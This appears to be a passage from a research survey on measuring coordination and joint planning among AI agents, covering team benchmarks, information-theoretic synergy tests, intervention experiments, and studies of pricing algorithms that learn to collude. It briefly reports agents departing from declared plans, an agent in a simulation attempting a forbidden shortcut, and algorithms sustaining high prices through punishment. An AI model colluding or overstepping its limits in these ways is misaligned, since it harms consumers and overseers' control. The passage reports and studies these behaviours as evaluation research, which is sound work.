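$$\mathrm{CCE} = \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}.$$

For example, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard must make a magic staff. The staff takes five sticks and a bead, and one log makes four sticks. The wizard already has a bead, so the tracing goes from the finished staff back to the sticks, then to the logs, then to the lumberjack, who gave logs to the woodworker in round 2 and to the wizard in round 4. Of the team's 27 actions, 12 lie on such a path, so the score is 12/27, or about 44%.

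Gemini 3 Flash had the best average CCE, 0.320. Every failed task counts as zero in this average, so Shu and colleagues' conclusion that less than a third of Gemini's actions contributed to success is misleading. On the tasks that Gemini completed, its average was 0.609, and multiplying this by its success rate of 52% gives roughly the published figure. DeepSeek's average was 0.125, but dividing this by its success rate of 20% gives about 0.63 on completed tasks, slightly better than Gemini. The models' CCE scores therefore differ mostly because their success rates differ.

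Teams that divide their work differently can also get the same CCE. A team of three equally active agents scores one third if all of one agent's actions are useful and none of the others' are, but also if a third of each agent's actions are useful. Shu and colleagues also define a separate score for each agent, which distinguishes these cases. The agents score 1, 0 and 0 in the first case and one third each in the second.

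The measure depends on a model's judgement of what caused what. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 actions (82%), and replacing GPT-4.1 with either of two other models did not change the ranking of the four agents' models. But the judge is instructed to mark any action that was even somewhat helpful, so a judge that follows the instructions can still mark actions the team did not need.

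### Shorter tests and newer models

Most other team benchmarks set shorter tasks. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues) covers both collaboration and competition and uses milestones to score their quality. Collab-Overcooked has agents cook in a shared kitchen. Shu and colleagues say that tasks in such benchmarks typically last fewer than 20 steps. AgentsNet places agents in a network where each can message only its neighbours, and has them solve problems such as electing a leader.

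*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) separates collaboration from individual skill most clearly. Two agents get the same six-by-six maze with different squares hidden, and they must agree on every move. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the pair ends up $b$ steps from the goal, its score is $(a-b)/a$, so a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route gets 0.75. Each of 32 models also solved the mazes alone with both partial maps, and nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. In one failed attempt, one copy of Grok 3 gave coordinates as row and column, and the other read them as column and row.

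The benchmarks differ in length, team size and what they score:

| Benchmark | Length of a run | Agents | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEM | Up to 10,000 steps | 3 | Ordinary and coordinated achievements |
| AgentWorld | 25–55 rounds | 3–20 | Success, checkpoints, causal share of actions |
| MultiAgentBench | Usually under 20 steps | Several | Completion and milestones |
| Collab-Overcooked | Usually under 20 steps | Up to 4 | Finished dishes and progress towards them |
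| AgentsNet | A few rounds of messages | Up to 100 | Correct solutions to network problems |
| Mazes of Davidson and colleagues | Up to 50 turns | 2 | Distance covered towards the goal |

The lengths are upper limits, and a team may finish much sooner. One AgentWorld team of 20 agents finished a trading task in six rounds. When Shu and colleagues cut the budget from 50 rounds to 10 on a sample of 35 tasks, Gemini's success rate fell from 54.3% to 37.1%, so about two-thirds of its success did not depend on a long run.

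Much stronger models have appeared since these tests. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. ALEM and AgentWorld tested none of these four, and ALEM's 13 models included no Claude model. Snorkel's exam also tests agents individually, so it shows little about teamwork. OpenAI has since begun training models to work together, so the published scores probably understate what current teams can do, by an unknown amount.

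### From a score to a plan

Completing a task does not show that a team had a joint plan, because the task usually does not need one. In ALEM, three very different kinds of team earned almost the same coordination score on Hard. Gemini's agents, which wrote plans and messages, scored 17.5%. The trained networks, which write no plans in words, scored 17.6%. The scripted policy, which followed a fixed list of priorities and simulated only one step ahead, scored 17.0%. The scripted policy had information the others lacked, so the comparison is not fair, but its result shows that a team can get this score without looking far ahead.

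Agents in ALEM can often coordinate by improvising, because the game displays when a task needs more than one agent. For example, an agent near a marked tree reads that the tree requires three agents in the same step. It can then ask the others to come over, and none of them has to think more than a few steps ahead. Gemma 4 31B earned 8.8% of the coordination points when it had these cues and an explanation of how joint actions work, and 0.7% when it had only the general guide to the game.

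One strong member can also account for much of a team's success. ALEM's base score does not depend on which agent unlocks an achievement. When Shu and colleagues gave a single agent all the roles and items of an AgentWorld team, it still completed 28.6% of the tasks. In the mazes, OpenAI's o3 paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second, while two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. An opening message in which o3 set out a coordinate system helped even when a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini then replaced o3. Such a message contributes to teamwork, but the partner may only need to follow instructions.

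Even when there clearly is a plan, the score doesn't show whose plan it is. In *SyncPlan* (2026), a central model writes a chain of actions for every agent in a single call, with synchronisation points and later corrections, and the system achieves a record success rate on an Overcooked benchmark. Under the broad definition this is a joint plan, but it is the coordinator's, and someone who saw only the success rate might attribute it to the agents that carry it out.

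Failures are just as hard to interpret. In a hard synchronous task, agents can agree on a target and a time and still fail because one of them is standing on the wrong side of a tree. Gemma 4 26B failed to produce a valid action more than a third of the time, which is more a formatting problem than a planning one, yet it had the second-highest coordination score on Hard. Evaluators can partly separate the causes by testing the same model alone, as Davidson and colleagues did. Tessera and colleagues ran a similar check with Gemma 4 31B, whose base score fell from 12.8% when it played alone to 7.3% in the full game on Hard. Adding teammates and coordination tasks made even the ordinary tasks harder, but the check does not show whether poor planning was the cause.

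CCE does not solve the problem. A team scores zero if it carries out a sensible joint plan but runs out of rounds one action before the end. CCE also tends to penalise foresight, because actions that prepare for a problem that never arises help nobody. An action can also be on the causal path without being part of any plan. For example, a lumberjack that cuts trees out of habit contributes as much to the staff as one that has worked out how many sticks the wizard will need.

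AgentWorld's baselines provide the most direct evidence on planning. Gemini 3 Flash agents that could not communicate completed 22.9% of tasks, but only 17.6% when they were also given a shared plan written by people. These percentages correspond to about 8 and 6 tasks out of 35, so the drop may be chance, but the plan brought no large benefit. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents without messages could not check on their teammates or repair the plan, and stalled while waiting for steps that never came. This is consistent with Grosz and Kraus's account, in which plans start out incomplete. An ordinary success rate does not separate having a good plan at the start from being able to maintain it.

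### Scoring the plan itself

A benchmark of joint planning would have to examine the plan before the team acts on it. Researchers already do this for single agents. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses a model to judge an agent's initial plan by the context and tools available when the agent wrote it. The model may not consider later events, so a lucky result cannot improve a poor plan's rating. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) grades the severity of a plan's flaws on a six-point scale, without requiring the plan to match one ideal solution. *PDEU-Bench* (2026) requires a plan before any tool use and an update after every attempted action, then scores the plan, its execution and the updates separately.

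Agents often depart from their plans, so scoring the plan alone is not enough. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had single agents write a plan and then act freely with the plan in their prompt. A program checked whether each agent carried out all the checkable steps in its plan in order, with extra actions allowed in between. The three models did so in 12% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks covering household tasks, web browsing and software repair, and in 42% to 68% of runs on a fourth, WebArena. Agents generally kept to short plans more often than long ones. Software that enforced the structure of the plan raised success from 48% to 92% on the household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on software repair.

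An agent can be right to depart from its plan, since it may have learned something that made the plan obsolete. But a declared plan, including one in Gemini's scratchpads, is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

Evaluators could ask each agent in a team for its plan separately, after the agents have talked but before any of them acts. They could then check whether the plans fit together: no two agents should expect to do the same job, each step should come after the steps it depends on, and the agents should name the same meeting place when several would do. If the plans fit only after the agents have talked, the agents have probably reached an agreement. The test would measure capability rather than propensity, because asking for a plan may produce one that the agents would not otherwise have made.

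The benchmark should also change the goal midway. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-agent simulation that does this. In its example, agents are repairing a water network when an authorised notice changes their task to delivering bottled water, while a ban on using a protected route stays in force. The notice may reach only one agent at first, and messages take time to arrive. The simulation records separately when each agent receives the notice, acknowledges it, adopts the new goal and first works towards it.

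These distinctions matter because different failures can look the same in a summary. Kim and colleagues constructed three runs in which the team completed no required tasks and one agent acknowledged the notice. In the first, that agent continued the old job anyway. In the second, a teammate that had never received the notice did the obsolete work. In the third, an agent tried to take a forbidden shortcut, and the simulator blocked it. A benchmark that reports only completed tasks and acknowledgements would give the three teams identical results, even though they need different repairs.

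Kim and colleagues also checked that their tasks were possible. A scripted team that passed the notice on before starting work completed all 36 test conditions when it had 36 steps. Their language-model results are much less informative, because they used a small model, Qwen3 4B, whose teams failed all three runs even when the goal never changed. In another test, the model had to acknowledge a notice, adopt the new goal and forward the notice, in that order. In every attempt it acknowledged the notice three times but never adopted the goal or forwarded the notice, so an evaluator who counted acknowledgements would have rated it highly.

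Partners can change as well as goals. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) test agents in Overcooked with teammates whose strategies shift partway through the task. Goel and colleagues measure a belief–action gap, the share of all decisions in which an agent correctly identifies what its partner is doing but carries out a skill that does not complement it. A large gap means that the agent often knows enough to adjust but doesn't. This comes close to testing Bratman's mutual responsiveness, which success rates don't measure, but it covers only how the agent responds to its partner, not how the partner responds to the agent.

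## Statistical tests of dependence between agents

Benchmarks need a task with a score, but much of what groups of agents do has no score. An evaluator can still test whether the agents' actions are statistically dependent. These tests need only a log of which agent did what and when, so they work on closed models and on agents that don't write down their plans.

### Mutual information

The basic measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities $X$ and $Y$ it is

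$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

measured in bits. If two agents each go left half the time and always make the same choice, their choices share 1 bit. Mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent, whereas a correlation coefficient can be zero when the relationship is not a straight line.

A high value doesn't show that the agents coordinated. Two agents that decide by looking at the same clock share as much information as two that agreed by message. Language models have a great deal in common even without a clock. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found that the three companies' models erred on the same questions in the same direction, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026),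 errors in estimating quantities correlated at 0.591 between different models. Thirty such estimates are worth only

$$\frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.591} \approx 1.65$$

independent ones. More accurate models also make more similar errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), so the problem may be getting worse. An evaluator who treated agreement as a sign of collusion would accuse nearly every pair of good models.

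### Information that only the pair carries

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin to decide whether to search the north or the south folder, and we want to predict whether both folders get searched. Knowing the first agent's choice doesn't help, because the second is equally likely to choose either folder. The second agent's choice is just as useless alone. Knowing both choices settles the matter. In logic, this is the exclusive-or function, and in bits

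$$I(X_1;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 1.$$

The whole bit is synergy, information that the two choices carry jointly and neither carries alone. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that two sources have about a target into four parts. Redundant information, $R$, is available from either source. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is available from only one of them, and synergy, $S$, only from both together:

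$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S,$$
$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2.$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the parts. Most researchers define redundancy and obtain synergy by subtraction:

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + R.$$

For each outcome of the target, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, then average over the outcomes. A simpler rule, minimum mutual information, sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$.

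The two agents in the example tossed their coins separately, yet they get the maximum synergy score. Synergy describes how sources relate to a target, so it doesn't by itself show that the sources depended on each other.

### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl's tests are the most thorough of this kind for language-model agents. They use the number game in which the target is hidden and the only feedback is "too high" or "too low". Each of the ten agents guesses between 0 and 50 without knowing how many others are playing. GPT-4.1 played 200 games with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt adds a short biography. The theory-of-mind prompt adds an instruction to think about what others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Because this last prompt tells the agents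 to complement one another, the experiment measures capability more than propensity.

Riedl subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess. If the target is 200, the equal share is 20, and a guess of 26 counts as +6. The main analysis records only whether each deviation is in the upper or lower half, which leaves one bit per agent per round. The group-level variable $V$ is the group's total error, reduced to one bit in the same way.

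The pairwise score measures synergy, with two agents' current states as the sources and their joint state in the next round as the target. Riedl calculates this score for all 45 pairs in a group and uses the median.

The whole-minus-parts criterion, which comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate agents do, taken one at a time and added up:

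$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

The triplet test computes $I_3$, which measures how well the current states of three agents together predict the group's next error. Subtracting the same measure for the most predictive pair among the three gives $G_3$, which is how much the third agent improves the prediction.

Short records produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compares each score with scores from data shuffled in two ways. The first shuffle randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents. The group's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role, so a score that depends on who guessed what will fall. The second randomly reorders two-round blocks of the game. This breaks links between what agents do now and what happens later, but about half of the links between consecutive rounds survive inside the blocks, so this comparison is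 conservative.

The results depend heavily on the test. The first row below gives the share of groups with a significant pairwise score. The others give p-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect:

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant pairwise score | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-minus-parts criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
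| Triplet information, $I_3$ | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Pairwise score, three bins, linear trend removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |
| Pairwise score, three bins, compared with lone searchers | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

Groups with the theory-of-mind prompt score lowest for synergy on the pairwise measure, but they are the only groups whose members' behaviour predicts the group's error in the triplet test. Even in these groups, $G_3$ was about zero, so adding a third agent to the best pair did not noticeably improve the prediction. Riedl attributes this to the agents all adjusting to the same public feedback without forming special ties with one another.

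The last two rows use three levels per agent instead of two and differ only in what Riedl removes from the data first. After a straight-line trend is removed, synergy remains in the plain and persona groups. When Riedl instead removes the behaviour of simulated agents that each search for the midpoint and ignore everyone else, synergy remains only in the theory-of-mind groups. The second comparison is more relevant to coordination, since agents searching alone also react to shared feedback. But a p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence in an analysis with this many tests.

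The whole-minus-parts result also looks weaker when each group is tested separately. Only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The tiny p-values come from pooling hundreds of groups.

Groups with the three prompts solved the game about equally often. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success alone, but each helped more when the other was high (interaction 0.24, p = 0.014). This makes sense because agents in the game have to respond to the same goal without all responding in the same way. The evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

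Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt for each. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14% of games, although in at least 80% of groups the agents differed systematically in how high they guessed or how they adjusted. Qwen3 had the clearest pairwise synergy of the four models but no significant triplet information. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved more games than Qwen3 with every prompt.

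### The case for a common measure

Riedl and Rosas argued in October 2026 that claims of emergence in AI should rest on information decomposition. They object that "synergy" now means an interaction between parts of a network in one field, a team's lead over single agents in another and a person's gain from an AI assistant in a third. As a result, researchers can't compare their claims or even properly disagree. A shared decomposition would also distinguish agents that all carry the same information from agents that contribute different pieces, both of which people call integration.

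Riedl and Rosas accept simpler measures as long as researchers state which part of the decomposition each measure captures. O-information, for example, gives the balance between redundancy and synergy and is much easier to calculate for large groups. But a balance near zero could mean that a group has neither or has plenty of both, and Riedl's success result suggests that these are very different groups.

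This is persuasive as a shared vocabulary but too permissive as a test of teamwork, as one of their own worked examples shows. If an outcome is true only when two independent fair bits are both true, the bits carry 0.31 bits of synergy about it. By symmetry, the figure is the same for an outcome that is true when at least one bit is true. So two agents that attempt a problem separately, each with an even chance of solving it, have synergy about whether at least one of them solves it, even though separate attempts are the baseline a team must beat to show teamwork.

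Riedl and Rosas treat a positive synergy score as a first step, to be followed by locating the synergy, identifying its cause, and then controlling and predicting it. They also ask researchers to report their choice of parts, target, time lag, redundancy measure and shuffle, and to try alternatives.

### Agents that never interact

Those choices matter a great deal. For example, three agents could complete many short runs. In round 1 of each run, each agent tosses a private coin and votes yes or no based on the result. In round 2, each repeats its vote. The agents have no contact and see no feedback.

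Any two of the agents together predict their joint state in round 2 perfectly, which is 2 bits, and each alone predicts its own half, which is 1 bit. Both redundancy rules that Riedl uses set $R$ to 1 bit because each agent supplies the same amount of information, even though the information is about different things. The pairwise synergy is therefore $2 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 1$ bit.

Theorists have known about this case since soon after Williams and Beer published their rule, and *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a replacement. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Many theorists hold that independent sources share no information here, so redundancy and synergy are both zero. Others reply that the four joint states could be relabeled A, B, C and D,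 and the probabilities would then not show which half of the target belongs to which source. The first view is better for groups of agents because an evaluator knows which vote belongs to which agent.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no definition can have all three of these attractive properties: no part is ever negative, information about a two-part target adds up part by part, and relabelling outcomes changes nothing. Riedl and Rosas answer that the definitions often agree in practice, and they recommend checking a result with a second measure from a different family. Riedl's two rules don't meet that standard because both fail on the repeated votes.

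The whole-minus-parts criterion avoids this dispute, because it uses only ordinary mutual information. It depends instead on the choice of $V$. If $V$ is the majority vote of the three agents, it predicts itself perfectly, which is 1 bit, while each agent's vote gives 0.19 bits about it. Then

$$\Psi = 1 - 3 \times 0.19 \approx 0.43,$$

and the agents pass, still without any contact. If $V$ is the first agent's vote, $\Psi$ is zero. Nothing about the agents has changed.

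The criterion can also miss real synergy, because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that carries it. Suppose ten agents all carry the same 0.15 bits about the group's next error. The criterion subtracts 1.5 bits, more than a one-bit error can contain, so $\Psi$ is negative whatever else the agents do. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the repeated information back in stages. In this example, the first stage adds back nine of the ten copies, or 1.35 bits. However, the correction needs a redundancy rule, so it reintroduces the dispute over definitions.

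Riedl's shuffles would not reveal that the pairwise score is false. Shuffling the votes at random removes each agent's tendency to repeat itself along with any dependence between agents, so the shuffled score drops and the original score looks significant. Riedl's main text describes a time shuffle that preserves each agent's own behaviour, but the procedure in the appendix reorders all the agents' records together. A better control would assemble mock groups from agents that played in different runs. The three voters would score just as highly in mock groups, which would show that their score came from each agent repeating itself.

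### Short records and shared causes

A group that solves Riedl's game stops playing, and nearly a quarter of the groups finished before round ten. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, show how serious this is. In small samples, chance patterns inflate all the parts, but synergy far more than redundancy. If each source has $K$ possible states and the target has $M$, their corrections work reliably when the number of observations satisfies

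$$N > 4MK^2.$$

Riedl's pairwise score has $K = 2$ and $M = 4$, so it needs more than 64 observations, or more than 324 with three levels per agent. The analysis of success used ten rounds, which contain nine transitions between rounds.

The usual correction is to subtract the score of shuffled data of the same length, which should be inflated by a similar amount. Riedl does this. In the brain recordings that *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) analyses, correction cut the average synergy from about 73 bits to 24. But the correction is less reliable below the threshold, and averaging over hundreds of groups reduces random error without removing the bias. The finding that synergy and redundancy help only in combination is plausible but needs replication with longer games.

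Shared causes are harder to remove because all ten agents in a group see the same feedback, which is both a common cause of their behavior and the only way they can affect one another. Mock groups would remove both the common cause and the agents' influence on one another, so they can't separate the two. The comparison with simulated lone searchers helps if real agents that ignored one another would behave like the simulated ones.

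Riedl's random assignment of prompts is stronger evidence than any of the shuffles because it shows that the theory-of-mind instruction changed how the groups behaved. But every agent in those groups received the same instruction, so the instruction is also a common cause of their behavior. As Liardi and colleagues point out, different mechanisms can produce identical statistics. To find out whether one agent responds to another, an experimenter has to change what one agent does and observe the other.

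### Looking further ahead

Riedl's main analysis compares each round with the next. This suits a game in which groups swing between too high and too low, but it detects only coupling between consecutive steps and would miss a plan whose benefit appears fifty steps later.

Increasing the lag is easy to program and expensive in data. A 60-round game contains 59 pairs of rounds that are one step apart but only 10 that are fifty steps apart. Even a clear link across fifty rounds could be a chain of fifty immediate reactions, or a slow drift that affected everyone. To rule these out, the evaluator has to take account of what happened in between, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly. If each agent's state is its last $h$ one-bit moves, it has $2^h$ possible values, and the rule of thumb becomes

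$$N > 4 \times 4 \times (2^h)^2 = 16 \times 4^h.$$

That is 64 observations for one move, about 16,000 for five and nearly 17 million for ten. When a project takes a group of agents three days, each run gives one observation of how the first day affected the third.

A test that uses only the agents' actions also misses any plan they keep in files. If the test includes the files' full text, almost no state will occur twice, so it would need far more data than a test that uses a coarse summary, such as whether a shared file names a meeting place. To choose that summary, however, the evaluator must guess in advance what the plan is about.

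Synergy also does not show that anyone intended the pattern. Rosas and colleagues applied the whole-minus-parts criterion to Conway's Game of Life, using the types of moving pattern on the grid as the group-level variable, and got 0.58 bits. A flock of ten simulated birds also met the criterion when the birds' tendency to avoid one another was moderate. The birds follow three rules about their neighbours and have no destination. Rosas and colleagues call such patterns causally emergent, but for observational data they use "causal" to mean only that the pattern helps with prediction.

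A well-executed plan, meanwhile, can have zero synergy. If the two agents that toss coins to choose between the north and south folders instead agree in advance that one will always search north and the other south, they cover both folders every time. The outcome no longer varies, so there is nothing to predict, and the synergy falls from one bit to zero.

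## Tests that interfere with the group

An experimenter can test for agreements that statistics miss by changing what one agent does. If one agent always searches the north folder and another the south, they may have agreed on this, or each may be following a default in its own instructions. The experimenter can force the first agent to search south for one round. If the two agreed to cover both folders, and the second agent can see what the first is doing, the second should move north or at least ask what is going on. If both are following defaults, the second will search south as usual and neither will search north.

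Interfering also shows whether a common cause explains why two agents act together. Suppose agents A and B both start work when a shared clock reaches noon. In the log, B always starts when A does. If the experimenter makes A start at ten, B stays idle until noon. In Judea Pearl's notation, the log gives $P(Y \mid X = x)$, the chance of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ happened to be $x$, while the experiment gives $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x))$, the chance of $Y$ when somebody sets $X$ to $x$. These probabilities can differ greatly if a common cause normally drives both $X$ and $Y$.

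Software agents suit these tests better than people do, because an experimenter can save the state of a whole group, run two copies from that point and change one thing in one of them. The other copy shows what would have happened without the change.

### Six ways to interfere

The table compares a joint plan with two rival explanations. The agents may be reacting only to their immediate surroundings, or they may be acting alike because of a common cause, such as a shared prompt or a habit from training.

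| Intervention | Joint plan | Local reactions only | Common cause or habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to deviate | Partners compensate, ask why or penalise it, even if their current step is unaffected | Only agents whose surroundings change respond | The others carry on |
| Remove or replace a member | Others take over its later tasks too, and brief a newcomer | Someone fills the gap once it gets in the way | The others carry on, and another copy of the model fits in without a briefing |
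| Cut or delay the channel | Agents keep to what they have agreed, then drift apart as circumstances change | Coordination stops at once if messages triggered it | No change |
| Move the goal | Agents revise their subplans together and pass on the news | Each agent changes when its own instructions or surroundings do | Agents carry on, or all change identically if they get the same new prompt |
| Block the usual means | Agents find another route and drop steps that relied on the old one | Each agent works around its own obstacle | Agents repeat the blocked step, stop or start again |
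| Shorten the known remaining time | Agents drop preparations that can no longer pay off | No change | No change |

A group with a plan may show none of these tendencies, for instance because its plan has enough slack to absorb the change. Moving the goal and blocking the means make up the counterfactual test that the wasp failed, so the same cautions apply.

Removing members can show who holds a plan. If the work stops when the orchestrator is removed but continues when any one worker is, the orchestrator probably held the plan. Cutting off communication partway through a game can show how far ahead the agents have agreed. If they still meet at the right places forty steps after their last message, though several other places would have worked too, they had probably agreed on those meetings forty steps ahead. Removing messages from a whole game, as Tessera and colleagues did in ALEM, can't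 show this because the agents never get a chance to agree.

### When a threat keeps prices high

Economists have the most experience with such tests because they want to know whether pricing algorithms collude. In a simulated market, they can calculate the competitive price and the price a monopolist would charge. They call a high price collusion only if they also find a reward–punishment scheme, in which each seller keeps its price high because its rival would respond to a cut.

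Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 in that period, but the rival then charges the low price for ever, and the best reply is to do the same. If both sellers have a discount factor of $\delta$, keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 15 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

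Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $10 \geq 15 - 9\delta$, so the discount factor must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. In general, if $R$ is the profit from cooperating, $T$ the profit from undercutting and $P$ the profit under competition, the condition is

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

A discount factor of 5/9 corresponds to an effective horizon of 2.25 periods. Sellers who change prices daily could therefore sustain a cartel while giving little weight to anything beyond the next few days, so even a proven case of collusion sustained by punishment would be weak evidence that agents can plan far ahead.

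Milder threats deter undercutting only if the agents are more patient. Undercutting gains 5 at once, and each period of price war costs 4, so a one-period war cannot deter it. A two-period war deters it if $4\delta + 4\delta^2 \geq 5$, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.72.

The threat fails altogether if both sellers know which period is the last and reason backwards from it. In the last period, neither can be punished later for undercutting, so both will undercut. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. A seller that reasons like this should undercut as soon as it learns the closing date. But people in laboratory games often keep cooperating until close to the end, so a slow reaction is only weak evidence that an agent isn't planning.

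### The forced price cut

The best-known experiment uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It tries prices at random at first, updates the table after each trial, and gradually settles on the prices with the highest estimates. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such algorithms compete in 1,000 simulated markets. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices based only on the previous period's prices, and had a discount factor of 0.95. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

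The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of periods or more to settle. By then their profits were, on average, 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one period, then let both return to their learned strategies. The other algorithm cut its price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the deviating algorithm's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

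The smallest price cuts tested by Calvano and colleagues are evidence that the algorithms punished deviations and were not merely settling back, as any stable system does after a push. When the researchers forced one algorithm's price down from 1.78 to 1.74, both algorithms charged about 1.55 in the next period. Settling back would not explain why prices first moved further away. The deviating algorithm also lowered its own price as soon as it regained control, although its rival's price was still high, as if it had learned that punishment would follow.

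They also trained algorithms that could not gain from punishment. With a discount factor of 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the possible gain to 16%. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

### Collusion or incomplete learning?

Critics doubt that the rival's price cut is a punishment. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price rises also set off price wars in the same kind of market. A seller that wants to deter undercutting has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more. The algorithms may instead have learned to fall back on low prices whenever they see an unfamiliar pair of prices.

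*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample. Two sellers start at the high price. Seller 1 always charges the high price, except that after undercutting seller 2 it charges the low price once more. Seller 2 charges the high price unless seller 1 has just undercut it. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to undercut, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Seller 1 loses money overall if its discount factor is above 0.27 (undercutting gains less in this market than in the example of 10, 15 and 6). This looks just like punishment, but seller 1 never responds when seller 2 undercuts it, so seller 2 is missing the easy profit it could make by undercutting in every period.

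An experimenter would find this out by also forcing seller 2 to deviate. A complete test would try every possible deviation by each seller. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) points out that researchers can do this with two prices, but that fifteen prices allow far too many strategies to enumerate.

Den Boer and colleagues allowed only two prices, so they could check every strategy the algorithms learned. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of the 1,000 simulations ended with strategies that deterred both sellers from undercutting. Much of the high pricing therefore had some other cause. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that one such cause is imperfect exploration, where an algorithm has not tried enough alternatives to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Identical algorithms that start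 together can also try the same prices at the same time and wrongly learn that their prices move together.

In reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguish genuine from spurious collusion and trace the spurious kind to one method of exploration. This method starts every estimate in the table far too high, so the algorithm tries each price until the results lower its estimate. Algorithms trained this way settled on high prices even without memory. Algorithms that explored at random charged high prices only when they had memory and gave substantial weight to the future. Otherwise they priced almost at cost. The algorithms with both memory and weight on the future punished forced price cuts, but those in the spurious cases did not. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answer Epivent and Lambin's finding by arguing that a strategy can punish every departure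 and still be collusive, although they admit that learning to punish price rises is puzzling.

This is a good answer to the claim that high prices come only from poor exploration. The original experiment also partly answers the counterexample. Calvano and colleagues checked whether each algorithm was making the best possible reply to the other, which seller 2 in the counterexample is not. Both algorithms were doing so in about half of the sessions, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of their profit. Still, the critics have shown that forcing one seller to cut its price proves little without that check. The dispute continues. Lambin argues from theoretical models that algorithms reach high prices because they learn at the same time, and that the apparent punishments are spurious.

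Replacing a member is another way to separate the explanations. A newcomer should be able to exploit a seller that never learned to respond much more easily than one with a real punishment strategy. In Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov's simulations in *Collusion by mistake*, some more sophisticated algorithms did exploit the seemingly collusive ones. Human replacements give less consistent results. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that markets mixing people and algorithms vary greatly because people choose such different strategies against the algorithms.

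### Language models that set prices

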